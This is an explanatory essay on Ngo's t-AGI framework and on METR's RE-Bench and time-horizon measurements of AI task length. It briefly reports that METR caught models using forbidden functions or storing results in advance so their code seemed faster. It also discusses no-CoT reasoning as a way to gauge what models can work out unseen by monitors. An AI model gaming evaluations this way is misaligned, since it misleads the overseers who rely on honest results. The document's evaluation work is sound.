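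Several of the steps require learning. A 1-hour AGI would need to learn the rules of a new game better than experts can in that time, a 1-day AGI would need to become good at playing it, and a 1-month AGI would need to become proficient in a whole new field. A system can't pass the longer steps using only what it already knows, as it could if they were just a list of finished products.

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into shorter parts.

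### Groups of people and superintelligence

A system that beats most experts might still lose to the best one, or to a team. To describe stronger systems, Ngo defines a (*t*,*n*)-AGI as a system that beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. This standard is stricter even when *n* is one, since a (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual person, while a 1-hour AGI only has to beat most experts.

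Multiplying the time by the number of experts doesn't measure difficulty. Twelve people working for a month and one person working for a year both put in twelve months of work. The twelve people would be much quicker at translating twelve manuals, but they might well write a worse novel. A system could beat the team at some tasks and the individual at others, so neither (1 month, 12) nor (1 year, 1) is the higher grade overall.

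Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. One reader pointed out that 8 billion people can't collaborate on one task, and asked how anyone would measure this. Nobody could measure it directly, but the definition is still useful for showing how far Ngo's idea of superintelligence is from a system that beats one good professional. Many people use "superintelligence" for something much weaker.

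### Why longer tasks might be harder for AI

A definition can be useless even though it can't be false. For example, nobody would expect to predict much by grading AI on the number of pages experts need to write up a task. Ngo accepts that the value of his framework is "ultimately an empirical matter". He claims that AI will master one-month tasks closer together in time than someone without the framework would expect, though not all at once. The framework would have failed if AI mastered some one-month tasks ten years before others, and some before most one-hour tasks.

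Ngo expects time to matter partly because staying coherent over a long period is hard. Someone running a large project has to remember why they made earlier decisions, notice when a plan has stopped working, and keep the parts consistent with each other. He observes that people still struggle with this, even though evolution presumably selected strongly for it.

Readers questioned the evolutionary part of the argument. One asked whether our ancestors ever needed to stay coherent for more than a day, and another answered that they had to plan months ahead when choosing where to live and hunt. A third argued that evolution had favoured a different kind of coherence, such as stable attachments and long-term memory, and that humans have had abstract thought for only about 50,000 years. The third objection is fairly good, because if evolution has had little time to make people good at long abstract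 projects, our difficulty with them is weak evidence that they are hard for AI.

Ngo's argument from training data is more specific to language models. A model learns from a particular range of situations, and the longer it works on a task, the further it may drift from that range. It also has to build on its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of making an error from which it never recovers. The chance that it has avoided such an error after *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the model never recovers. A model that notices and repairs its errors can keep working much longer, and developers can make long tasks more familiar by training models on them.

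Ngo's next reason is that each training attempt at a long task uses more computing power, a point he takes from a model of AI progress by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Each attempt also takes more calendar time, so developers can collect fewer of them. If 1,000 copies of a system worked around the clock for a year at human speed, they could make about 8.8 million attempts at one-hour tasks, but only about 55,000 at one-month tasks of 160 hours each. AI can often work faster than people, which raises both numbers, but it can't do much to speed up tasks that depend on the outside world. Someone founding a startup, for example, has to wait for customers to decide whether they like the product.

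Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, disputed the assumption that AI needs to practise long tasks to become good at them. In his view, developers could train mostly on shorter tasks and then add a little training on longer ones. If he is right, the cost of long episodes, though real, won't hold AI back much. Whether he is right depends on how well skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, which only experiments can settle.

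Ngo also thought that the way AI systems were designed in 2023 might make them bad at long tasks, but he put little weight on this because he expected researchers to find fixes.

He judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He based these placements on impressions rather than on tests of the systems against timed experts. He had devised the framework two years earlier and thought it deserved some credit for describing what had happened since, though he admitted he wouldn't have published it if he had changed his mind.

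Later placements also rest on judgement. *What is the t-AGI framework?*, an explainer, says that the systems of mid-2025 had reached one minute and were "close to" one hour, but also that 1-hour AGIs are a few years off. The second claim assumes that *t* doubles every seven months, so that getting from a minute to an hour would take 5.9 doublings, or about 41 months. This doubling time comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, but METR measured the length of tasks that AI completes about half the time, not the *t* at which a system beats most experts on most tasks. The two may grow at similar rates, but that needs an argument.

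### A system with uneven abilities

One reader asked Ngo how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The answer depends on whether the list of tasks changes with *t*.

If it does, each task has a longest time limit at which the system still beats most experts. The system will normally beat them at every shorter limit too, because people rarely do better work with less time. It is a *t*-AGI if this longest limit is at least *t* on more than half of the tasks, so the highest *t* it reaches is the median of the longest limits.

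On a list of eleven tasks, a system might beat experts who have a day on six, but only experts who have a second on the other five. It counts as a 1-day AGI. Swapping one of those six for another task on which it only beats experts who have a second makes it a 1-second AGI. Its *t* falls by a factor of 28,800, or nearly 15 halvings, although the system hasn't changed. If its limits were all between half an hour and two hours, its *t* would stay in that range whichever tasks were chosen from the list. As with a weighted average of test scores, the problem arises because the system's abilities are uneven across tasks.

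It is also unclear what counts as one task. Suppose a lawyer answers 60 emails in an hour and spends the other seven hours of the day on a brief. A system that could handle only the emails would do 60 of the 61 tasks but only an eighth of the day's work, so it would seem much closer to replacing the lawyer if we counted tasks instead of hours. Another reader suggested using a language model to generate the list of cognitive tasks by a fixed procedure. That would let different researchers use the same list, but the list would depend on the model's training data, which probably isn't a representative sample of what people do.

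A fixed list of tasks would also make it trivial to be a 1-second AGI if the list contained enough long projects. Nobody can write an operating system in a second, so any system that produced a few useful lines of code would beat every expert at that task. Ngo avoids this problem by giving different example tasks for each length of time, roughly those that people could sensibly do in that time.

With separate lists, however, a system can qualify at a long *t* and fail at a shorter one. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of tasks on the list for time *t* at which the system beats most experts who have that long. The system is a *t*-AGI if *p*(*t*) is more than half. Suppose the results are

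*p*(1 second) = 40%, *p*(1 minute) = 60%, *p*(1 hour) = 55%, *p*(1 day) = 30%.

This system is a 1-minute AGI and a 1-hour AGI but not a 1-second AGI. It might be a text-only model that gives good legal opinions but can't recognise objects in pictures, which is one of Ngo's one-second tasks. Real systems have had similar gaps. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which ordinary people averaged 60% (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, 2025). Current systems are far ahead of o3.

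A reader proposed defining a system's *t* as the first *t* at which it reaches expert level on most tasks. Taken literally, this gives the system above a *t* of one minute. But a system that qualified at every length from a second to a year would get a *t* of one second, which can't be right. Using the longest *t* at which a system qualifies would hide the failure of the system above at one second. Also requiring a system to qualify at every shorter length would leave the system above with no *t*. Reporting *p*(*t*) for each length seems better than choosing between these rules.

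Ngo doesn't expect the problem to arise much, because he predicts that the first 100*t*-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take only time *t*. For example, the first 100-minute AGI would be far better than anyone at one-minute tasks. But this is a forecast about the systems that people will build, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

### What Ngo predicted for the end of 2025

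Ngo gave a probability above 50% to each of ten predictions about what neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI, would do by the end of 2025. He expected most of them to come true within about two years of spring 2023, but allowed nine more months because other people might grade them differently. With probabilities only somewhat above half, several failures out of ten would be unsurprising.

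| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Beat any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes | Failed |
| 5% of American adults report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and 1% report a strong attachment to one | Probably true |
| Generate coherent five-minute films | Probably true with human help, doubtful without |
| Write award-winning short stories and publishable books of 50,000 words | Depends on the prize and the amount of human help |
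| Design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Depends on what counts as distribution |
| Do better than most peer reviewers | Disputed |
| Have human-level awareness of their own situation | No agreed test |
| Beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans | Unsettled |
| Pass the 2023 tests of whether a model can replicate on its own | Unsettled |
| Cooperate on a task without training in groups | Unsettled |

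The clearest failure is the prediction about ten-minute computer tasks. The Manifold market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* resolved to "no" on 17 January 2026. Manifold is a site where people bet play money on future events, and the market's creator had promised to judge it by asking users for counterexamples. The market covered only publicly available models, so an unreleased one could have met the standard, but there is no particular reason to think one did.

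The prediction also required a system to beat any human at every task, whereas a 10-minute AGI only has to beat most experts at most tasks. A single task was enough to refute it. One trader in Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks* proposed typing your best guess of where the US president is right now. Some people know the answer, and no model could beat them, however intelligent it was. The prediction's failure is very weak evidence about whether the systems of late 2025 were 10-minute AGIs.

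The prediction about romance probably came true, but surveys give very different figures. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had recently used AI for some kind of companionship. Of those, 9% had ever used AI for sexual chat or roleplay, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. That is only 2.4% of adult internet users, but it excludes romantic conversations that weren't sexual.

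Psychiatric Times (2026) cites a 2025 study by the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University in which 31% of young men and 23% of young women had talked with an AI romantic partner. If young adults are about a fifth of all adults, those who had done so would make up 5.4% of the adult population, even if nobody older had. But some of them may have tried it only once, and Ngo specified multiple interactions.

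Other surveys give higher numbers but are less useful. The American Planning Association reports that 19% of American adults had talked to an AI companion romantically or knew someone who had, so one user can add many acquaintances to the figure. The Independent reported that almost a third of respondents to a survey by Vantage Point, a counselling practice, claimed an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot, which seems too high to take at face value.

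The part about strong attachment is easier to believe because it required only 1% of adults. In the Elon University survey, 39% of companion users, or about 10% of adult internet users, agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. Feeling understood isn't the same as being attached, and the survey came out in June 2026, but only a tenth of those people would need to have been strongly attached by the deadline.

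Whether AI can make a film depends largely on what the human does. The filmmaker Hooroo Jackson lists several AI-generated feature films on his website, including a computer-animated one that premiered in November 2025. If his descriptions are accurate, someone willing to direct and choose the material could easily have made a five-minute film with AI. Full automation seems to have been harder. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes a system that makes films without such help, and says that its short films had the same problems as its long one. Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the AI video company Runway, told El País that 60 or 90 minutes with consistent characters and story "still isn’t possible", according to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* But he was talking about films at least twelve times as long as the ones Ngo had in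 mind.

The prediction about fiction has a similar problem, and "award-winning" could refer to any prize. *Like sunrise over a sink* (Werdmuller, 2026) cautiously discusses a story that won a well-known prize in 2026 and appears to be AI-generated. Even if AI did write it, the award came after Ngo's deadline. In *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic who had begun reading the results of an AI fiction contest thought they were "not slop" but "not especially good", and added that much human fiction is no better. A commenter on *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) proposed a more informative test for whole books. Entrants would submit a fully automated program, the organisers would run it, and the resulting novel would go on sale to see whether anyone wanted it.

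The Manifold market *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps* stood at 29% in November 2025. Its criteria were much stricter than Ngo's prediction, since an app needed about 100,000 users, or 1,000 who each paid $10, and most apps by human programmers never reach either number. Under Ngo's wording, a simple app that a system built and published alone would count even if nobody downloaded it.

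Traders were less certain about peer review. In August 2025, they gave a 73% chance on Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*. The market's creator planned to ask Ngo whether AI beat the median reviewer at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, on two counts that could have different answers: whether readers preferred its reviews and whether it caught important errors. One trader complained that AI reviews were mostly generic and rarely identified specific mistakes. The creator had looked through human reviews of rejected papers and estimated that more than a tenth made no substantial comment on the paper. An AI might well beat the median reviewer in such a group and still miss the flaws that people value peer review for catching.

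Of the remaining predictions, the one about replication refers to the most specific test, a set of tasks that the Alignment Research Center (unrelated to ARC Prize) used in 2023 to see whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. To check the prediction, someone would have to run the 2023 version of those tasks on a model from late 2025. Checking the prediction about planning would require a large comparison too, because Ngo meant that AI would write better business plans than any individual human, averaged over all the businesses that have hired McKinsey. The prediction about cooperation without group training is difficult for outsiders to confirm, since they rarely know everything that went into a model's training.

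Ngo also listed four things the best humans would still do better than AI: writing novels, pursuing a plan robustly over several days, making scientific breakthroughs, and typical manual work. On breakthroughs, *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2025. That fits Ngo's expectation, though a much smaller result could still be a breakthrough. But by the middle of 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports, there was news of AI proving dozens of obscure theorems.

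These results are weak evidence about the framework, because the predictions don't follow from it. Ngo described them as mostly intuitions that the framework had informed. Only one of the ten gives a task time, and several concern things that have no task time, such as how many people become attached to a chatbot. Some require much more capable AI than he expected by then. In 2023 he thought that 1-hour AGIs were a couple of years away, or around 2025. Yet he predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would outdo most peer reviewers and develop whole apps, and he lists reviewing papers and developing apps as tasks for a 1-day AGI. He also predicted that AI would write books of 50,000 words, which usually take a person far longer than a day.

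If AI had learned to write good books before it could handle ten-minute office tasks, the prediction about books would have come true, but the framework would have looked worse. The expectation that people would stay ahead of AI at plans lasting several days fits the framework much better, because it implies that AI would master longer work later. A proper test would time skilled people on tasks of many lengths from the same field and check whether AI mastered the short ones first.

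## Comparing people and AI under a time limit

The most direct way to compare people with AI over time is to give both the same task and the same number of hours, and compare their scores at several points along the way. Ngo's *t*-AGI, by contrast, puts a time limit only on the people. In November 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR released RE-Bench, a benchmark they built for such comparisons.

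### Seven research tasks

RE-Bench covers research engineering, the practical side of AI research, such as speeding up code and training models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the benchmark's seven tasks.

| Task | What participants have to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a language model further, without changing what it does | Running time |
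| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast low-level code for a graphics chip | Running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled | Errors in predicting text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for one over 50 times as large | Quality of the settings and accuracy of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without using division or exponentiation | Errors in predicting text |
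| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a good chatbot | Share of wins against two other versions, with an AI judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems | Share of 175 problems solved |

These results come in different units, so METR converts them to a common scale. As METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) explains, the code that participants start with scores 0, and a reference solution scores 1. An expert spent much longer than eight hours on each reference solution. If *y* is a participant's result, then

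score = (*y* − *y*_start) / (*y*_reference − *y*_start).

For running times, *y* is the logarithm of the time. Suppose the original script takes 400 seconds and the reference solution takes 100. A version that takes 200 seconds scores 0.5, because it halves the time once and the reference solution halves it twice. A version that takes 50 seconds scores 1.5, so a participant can score higher than the reference solution.

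METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 people with professional experience in machine learning. They were graduate students, applicants for METR's research jobs and contacts of its staff, and METR matched them to tasks in their own area. They worked on almost the same computer set-up as the AI systems. They could also use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues point out that this may have raised their scores.

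### How the lead changed hands

With two hours per task, the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts, according to Stanford HAI's annual *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the AI systems, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high. The AI systems used two models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

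The AI's fourfold lead at two hours reflects the experts' slow start more than the AI's ability. The experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours, and the best AI was slightly below that. Extra time can't lower the AI's best score, so the AI was also below 0.64 at two hours. The experts had a quarter of the AI's score at that point, so they must have averaged less than 0.16 and made at least three quarters of their progress in the last six hours.

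People are slow to start because they have to read the instructions, find their way around unfamiliar code and look things up. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at METR's tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of information, such as how to set up a network connection. A language model can read the code in seconds and has much of this information ready. Some tasks required little more than that. Stanford HAI reports that AI could write the low-level code for graphics chips faster than any human expert.

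The AI systems of 2024 were much worse at using the later hours. An expert whose first idea fails usually learns from the failure and tries a better one. Kwa and colleagues examined failed runs on a wider set of METR's tasks. GPT-4 kept repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of its 31 failed runs. OpenAI's o1 rarely did that, but it gave up too early in 16 of its 32.

METR thinks its instructions may also have lowered the human scores at both two and eight hours, because it asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best possible score by the end of the eighth. An expert who cared only about the two-hour score might have started with easy improvements, while one who cared only about the eight-hour score might have spent the first few hours on a more ambitious design.

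The result at two hours doesn't qualify the AI systems of 2024 as 2-hour AGIs. All seven tasks come from one field, and METR designed them to take about eight hours, whereas a 2-hour AGI would have to beat people at tasks they can sensibly do in two hours.

### Taking the best of several attempts

METR based its human scores for 16 and 32 hours on experts' eight-hour attempts. It took the better of two experts' attempts for 16 hours and the best of four for 32. It also used shorter runs to score AI on longer time budgets. Each DeepSeek-V3 run lasted half an hour, for example, so the model's eight-hour score was the best of 16 runs.

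This method favours systems whose results vary a lot. Suppose a half-hour run has a 5% chance of finding a good solution. The chance that at least one of *k* runs finds it is

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 56% for 16 runs and 96% for 64. A system that almost always fails can therefore look reliable if it has 32 hours. But if the solution takes a long series of experiments, each building on the last, the chance of finding it in half an hour may be zero, and then no number of fresh starts will help. This is probably another reason why the AI gained less from longer budgets.

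METR left the scaling-law task, one of the seven, out of its tests of DeepSeek-V3 because the results depended too much on luck. Models often did well because they happened to pick good numbers, and taking the best of many runs would have rewarded guessing.

Taking the best attempt also requires a quick way to identify it. RE-Bench has an automatic scorer, but a law firm with 64 drafts of the same brief would need a lawyer to read them, which might take longer than writing one from scratch. Even with an automatic scorer, the highest score may come from cheating. METR checks some runs by hand because it has caught models using forbidden functions, or storing results in advance so that their code seemed to run faster.

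Four experts working a day each could do better or worse than one expert working four days. The one expert could build on the first day's work, but the four bring different approaches, and only the most successful one counts. The experts' twofold lead at 32 hours therefore partly reflects how much experts differ from each other. Their progress between the second hour and the eighth is better evidence that people make good use of extra time, because the same people were working throughout.

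Whether experts or AI do better at eight hours has very likely changed again since 2024. But DeepSeek-V3, which METR tested in early 2025, did only about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile when given eight hours per task, and it needed 16 hours to match what o1 achieved in one. OpenAI's o3 reportedly did worse on RE-Bench than some other models that spring, but a commenter on *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* cautioned against reading much into such a small sample.

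The systems of 2026 are far stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from that spring, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it could complete tasks of that length about half the time. METR counts the RE-Bench tasks as eight-hour tasks in these calculations, and its pass mark is the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. The 16-hour figure also covers many other software tasks, so it doesn't give Mythos Preview's score on RE-Bench, but it would be surprising if the experts were still ahead.

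### The human's clock and the AI's clock

"This AI can do eight-hour tasks" normally refers only to how long the tasks take a human, as in Ngo's definition. RE-Bench and some competitions give people and AI the same time limit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's 4.5-hour limit.

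A time limit for an AI is hard to interpret, because how much the AI can do in an hour depends on the computers it runs on as well as the model. METR warns that its RE-Bench results are sensitive to how quickly the company hosting the model can generate text. On servers twice as fast, the same model could try about twice as many ideas in eight hours without being any more intelligent.

A limit on text would avoid this problem. In its other tests of DeepSeek-V3, METR capped each run at ten hours and two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* explained that METR had originally set the token cap high enough not to hold models back, since they tended to stop improving quite early in a run, but that the cap might already be out of date. The choice of cap matters more as models get better at using long runs.

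Hours are even less informative when many copies of a model work together. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which groups of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

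If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total. But 20 agents working in parallel could do 800 hours of work in 40 hours, less than two days, and computing cost about $22.50 per agent-hour, which is cheap for research. A comparison at equal hours of work might therefore favour people much more than one at equal cost or by a fixed deadline. The agents succeeded on a problem that people had chosen, with scoring rules that people had written, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

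Comparing speed alone can also miss differences in quality. PPC Land's *AI agents complete human work 88% faster but with significant quality gaps* describes a study in which Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues gave 48 workers and four AI agent systems the same 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. The agents finished much sooner, but their work had significant flaws. Under a shared time limit, they could have used the remaining time to check their work and try again, but this would have helped only if they could detect the flaws in their first attempt.

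### Answering without written-out reasoning

A language model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, which takes up much of its time on a hard problem. Researchers can severely limit the model's time by telling it to answer immediately. It can then use only the calculations inside its network, and can't write down an intermediate result and come back to it.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test from September 2026. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written-out reasoning.) The test used 37 benchmarks, and in 31 of them the model had to give a very short answer with no working. Astra was estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. The same method had given 3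 minutes for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.5.

These figures for Astra are rough because the tests were nearly saturated. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so there were too few failures to show the limit of its ability. The short-answer benchmarks alone gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. To get a more sensible figure, the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. With only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, the estimate was about 43 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes.

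One reader asked what justified assuming complete failure, since the curve fitted to the real results hadn't predicted it. The reply was that Astra already fails at many much shorter tasks when it can't write out its reasoning. For example, it solved only 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are number puzzles a little like sudoku. It seems safe to assume that a model would fail at 96 hours' worth of work if it had to answer at once, but the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

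Even an hour is far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos Preview, which could reason at length and use tools. The models and tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much the restriction lowers performance. More direct evidence comes from Astra itself, whose accuracy on competition maths questions rose by about 12 percentage points from 77% when the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they let the network do more calculation before it answers. If adding these numbers helps, useful reasoning should help considerably more.

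A model's human task time therefore depends on how the model is run. People often monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, and Astra's figure without written-out reasoning helps estimate how much a model could work out without leaving anything to read. Someone deciding whether to give Astra a day's programming would want a figure measured with written-out reasoning.

### A speed-up that nobody has timed

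Anthropic gives every new Claude model a task much like the first one in RE-Bench. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

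This puts Mythos Preview far ahead of what a researcher could do in a working day, but it doesn't show how many days the researcher would need to catch up. A fourfold speed-up is two doublings, and a 52-fold one is about 5.7. If every doubling took the same time, a researcher would need 11 to 23 hours to reach 52-fold. If each doubling took twice as long as the one before, they would need 68 to 136 hours. They might also run out of ideas at tenfold and never reach 52-fold. Human time is only given for the fourfold speed-up, which is too early on the curve to tell these cases apart.

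The speed-up can't substitute for a time either. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't mean real training runs would be 52 times as fast. With more wasteful starting code, both the researcher and Mythos Preview would have achieved larger speed-ups without being any better at the job.

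## Measuring the length of tasks AI can complete

METR avoids the problem with Anthropic's speed-up figures by timing people first. It pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, records how long each task takes, and finds the task length at which an AI system's chance of success falls to half. That length is the system's 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 and credit Ngo with the idea of using human time to put AI abilities in context.

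### Timing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of software tasks, supplied 97 of them, each taking a person between one minute and 30 hours. METR wrote another 66, each a single step in a programmer's work that takes 30 seconds or less, to place models from before 2023 on the scale. The other seven are the research tasks from RE-Bench.

| Task | Human task time |
|---|---|
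| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies about 30 times as fast by using a graphics chip | 8 hours |

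The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where it publishes its latest measurements.

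A task's human task time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. To get the geometric mean of *n* times, you multiply them together and take the *n*th root. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale based on doublings because two hours is double one hour and half of four.

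METR leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long a task takes people. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, baseliners succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR can't simply average in the failures, because someone who gives up after 20 minutes hasn't shown that the task takes 20 minutes. But the people who failed would probably have needed longer than the people who succeeded. If two people finish in two hours and two others are still stuck after six, METR records two hours, although a typical member of the group needs longer. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

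METR also has to count every AI run as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark. In HCAST, this is the target score that the baseliners were trying to reach. How far a run scores above or below the mark doesn't affect the result, so a run that just misses it counts the same as one that achieves nothing.

Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. Some tasks are close variants of each other, so the researchers weighted each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a task with no variants, rather than 16 times.

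### Fitting the curve

At this point METR has a human time for every task and a record of which runs each model passed. It assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the human task time in this way:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds at a task, *t* is its human task time, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is σ(0), or 50%, whatever *β* is.

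Epoch uses the same kind of curve for its capabilities index, but METR uses the time a task takes humans instead of a difficulty inferred from AI scores.

With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

A model with a horizon of 120 minutes and a *β* of 1 has a 1/(1 + 30/120), or 80%, chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task. Its chance falls to 67% at one hour, 33% at four hours, and 1/(1 + 480/120), or 20%, at eight hours. A second model with the same horizon but a *β* of 2 would succeed 94% of the time at 30 minutes and 6% of the time at eight hours, so the horizon alone doesn't show how quickly a model's reliability falls as tasks get longer.

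METR can't observe *h* or *β* directly, so it estimates them with logistic regression. This finds the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. If the first model above passed half of its eight-hour runs, a two-hour horizon would fit poorly because it predicts a 20% success rate, and the regression would give a higher *h*.

Kwa and colleagues found that the curve fits the results fairly well. The main exception is a sudden drop in success between tasks that take less than a minute and longer ones. The very short tasks came from a different collection and involve only a single step, which may explain the drop.

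### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they took the people who did them. Many people instead take it to be how long an AI can work by itself. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, for example, describes METR as testing "how long" AI systems "can autonomously handle" difficult tasks. METR finds that when an AI succeeds at a task, it is typically several times faster than a person, because it looks up less, writes code more quickly and often gets it right without repeated revisions. A model with a two-hour horizon might take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

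A program can run unattended for a month without having a long horizon. A script that checks a website for changes every minute only repeats a very short task. By the same reasoning, METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

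According to METR, a 50% success rate at a given task length falls somewhere between always succeeding at half of the tasks and succeeding half the time at each of them. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, passed every run on about a third of METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

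Having a two-hour horizon is very different from being a 2-hour AGI, which has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon only has to reach the pass mark about half the time on two-hour tasks from a suite of mostly software work. It doesn't have to beat anyone or be able to do other kinds of work, such as planning a lesson or reading an X-ray.

An AI that meets the 50% standard on the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench is not obviously less reliable than the baseliners METR hired, who passed only about half of their own attempts at those tasks. The comparison is rough, since some baseliners may have given up on tasks they could have finished.

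### From two seconds to about a working week

In the original paper, the 2019 model GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that progress might already have sped up.

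In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the measurements, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of the others, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to new software for running the tests and measured 14 models again. The table shows five of those models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

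| Model | First version (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Every new estimate is inside the old interval, but the estimate for the oldest model went down and those for the newer models went up, so the line through them became steeper. The old figures give 5.7 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the new ones give 6.5 over the same period.

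| Models released | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

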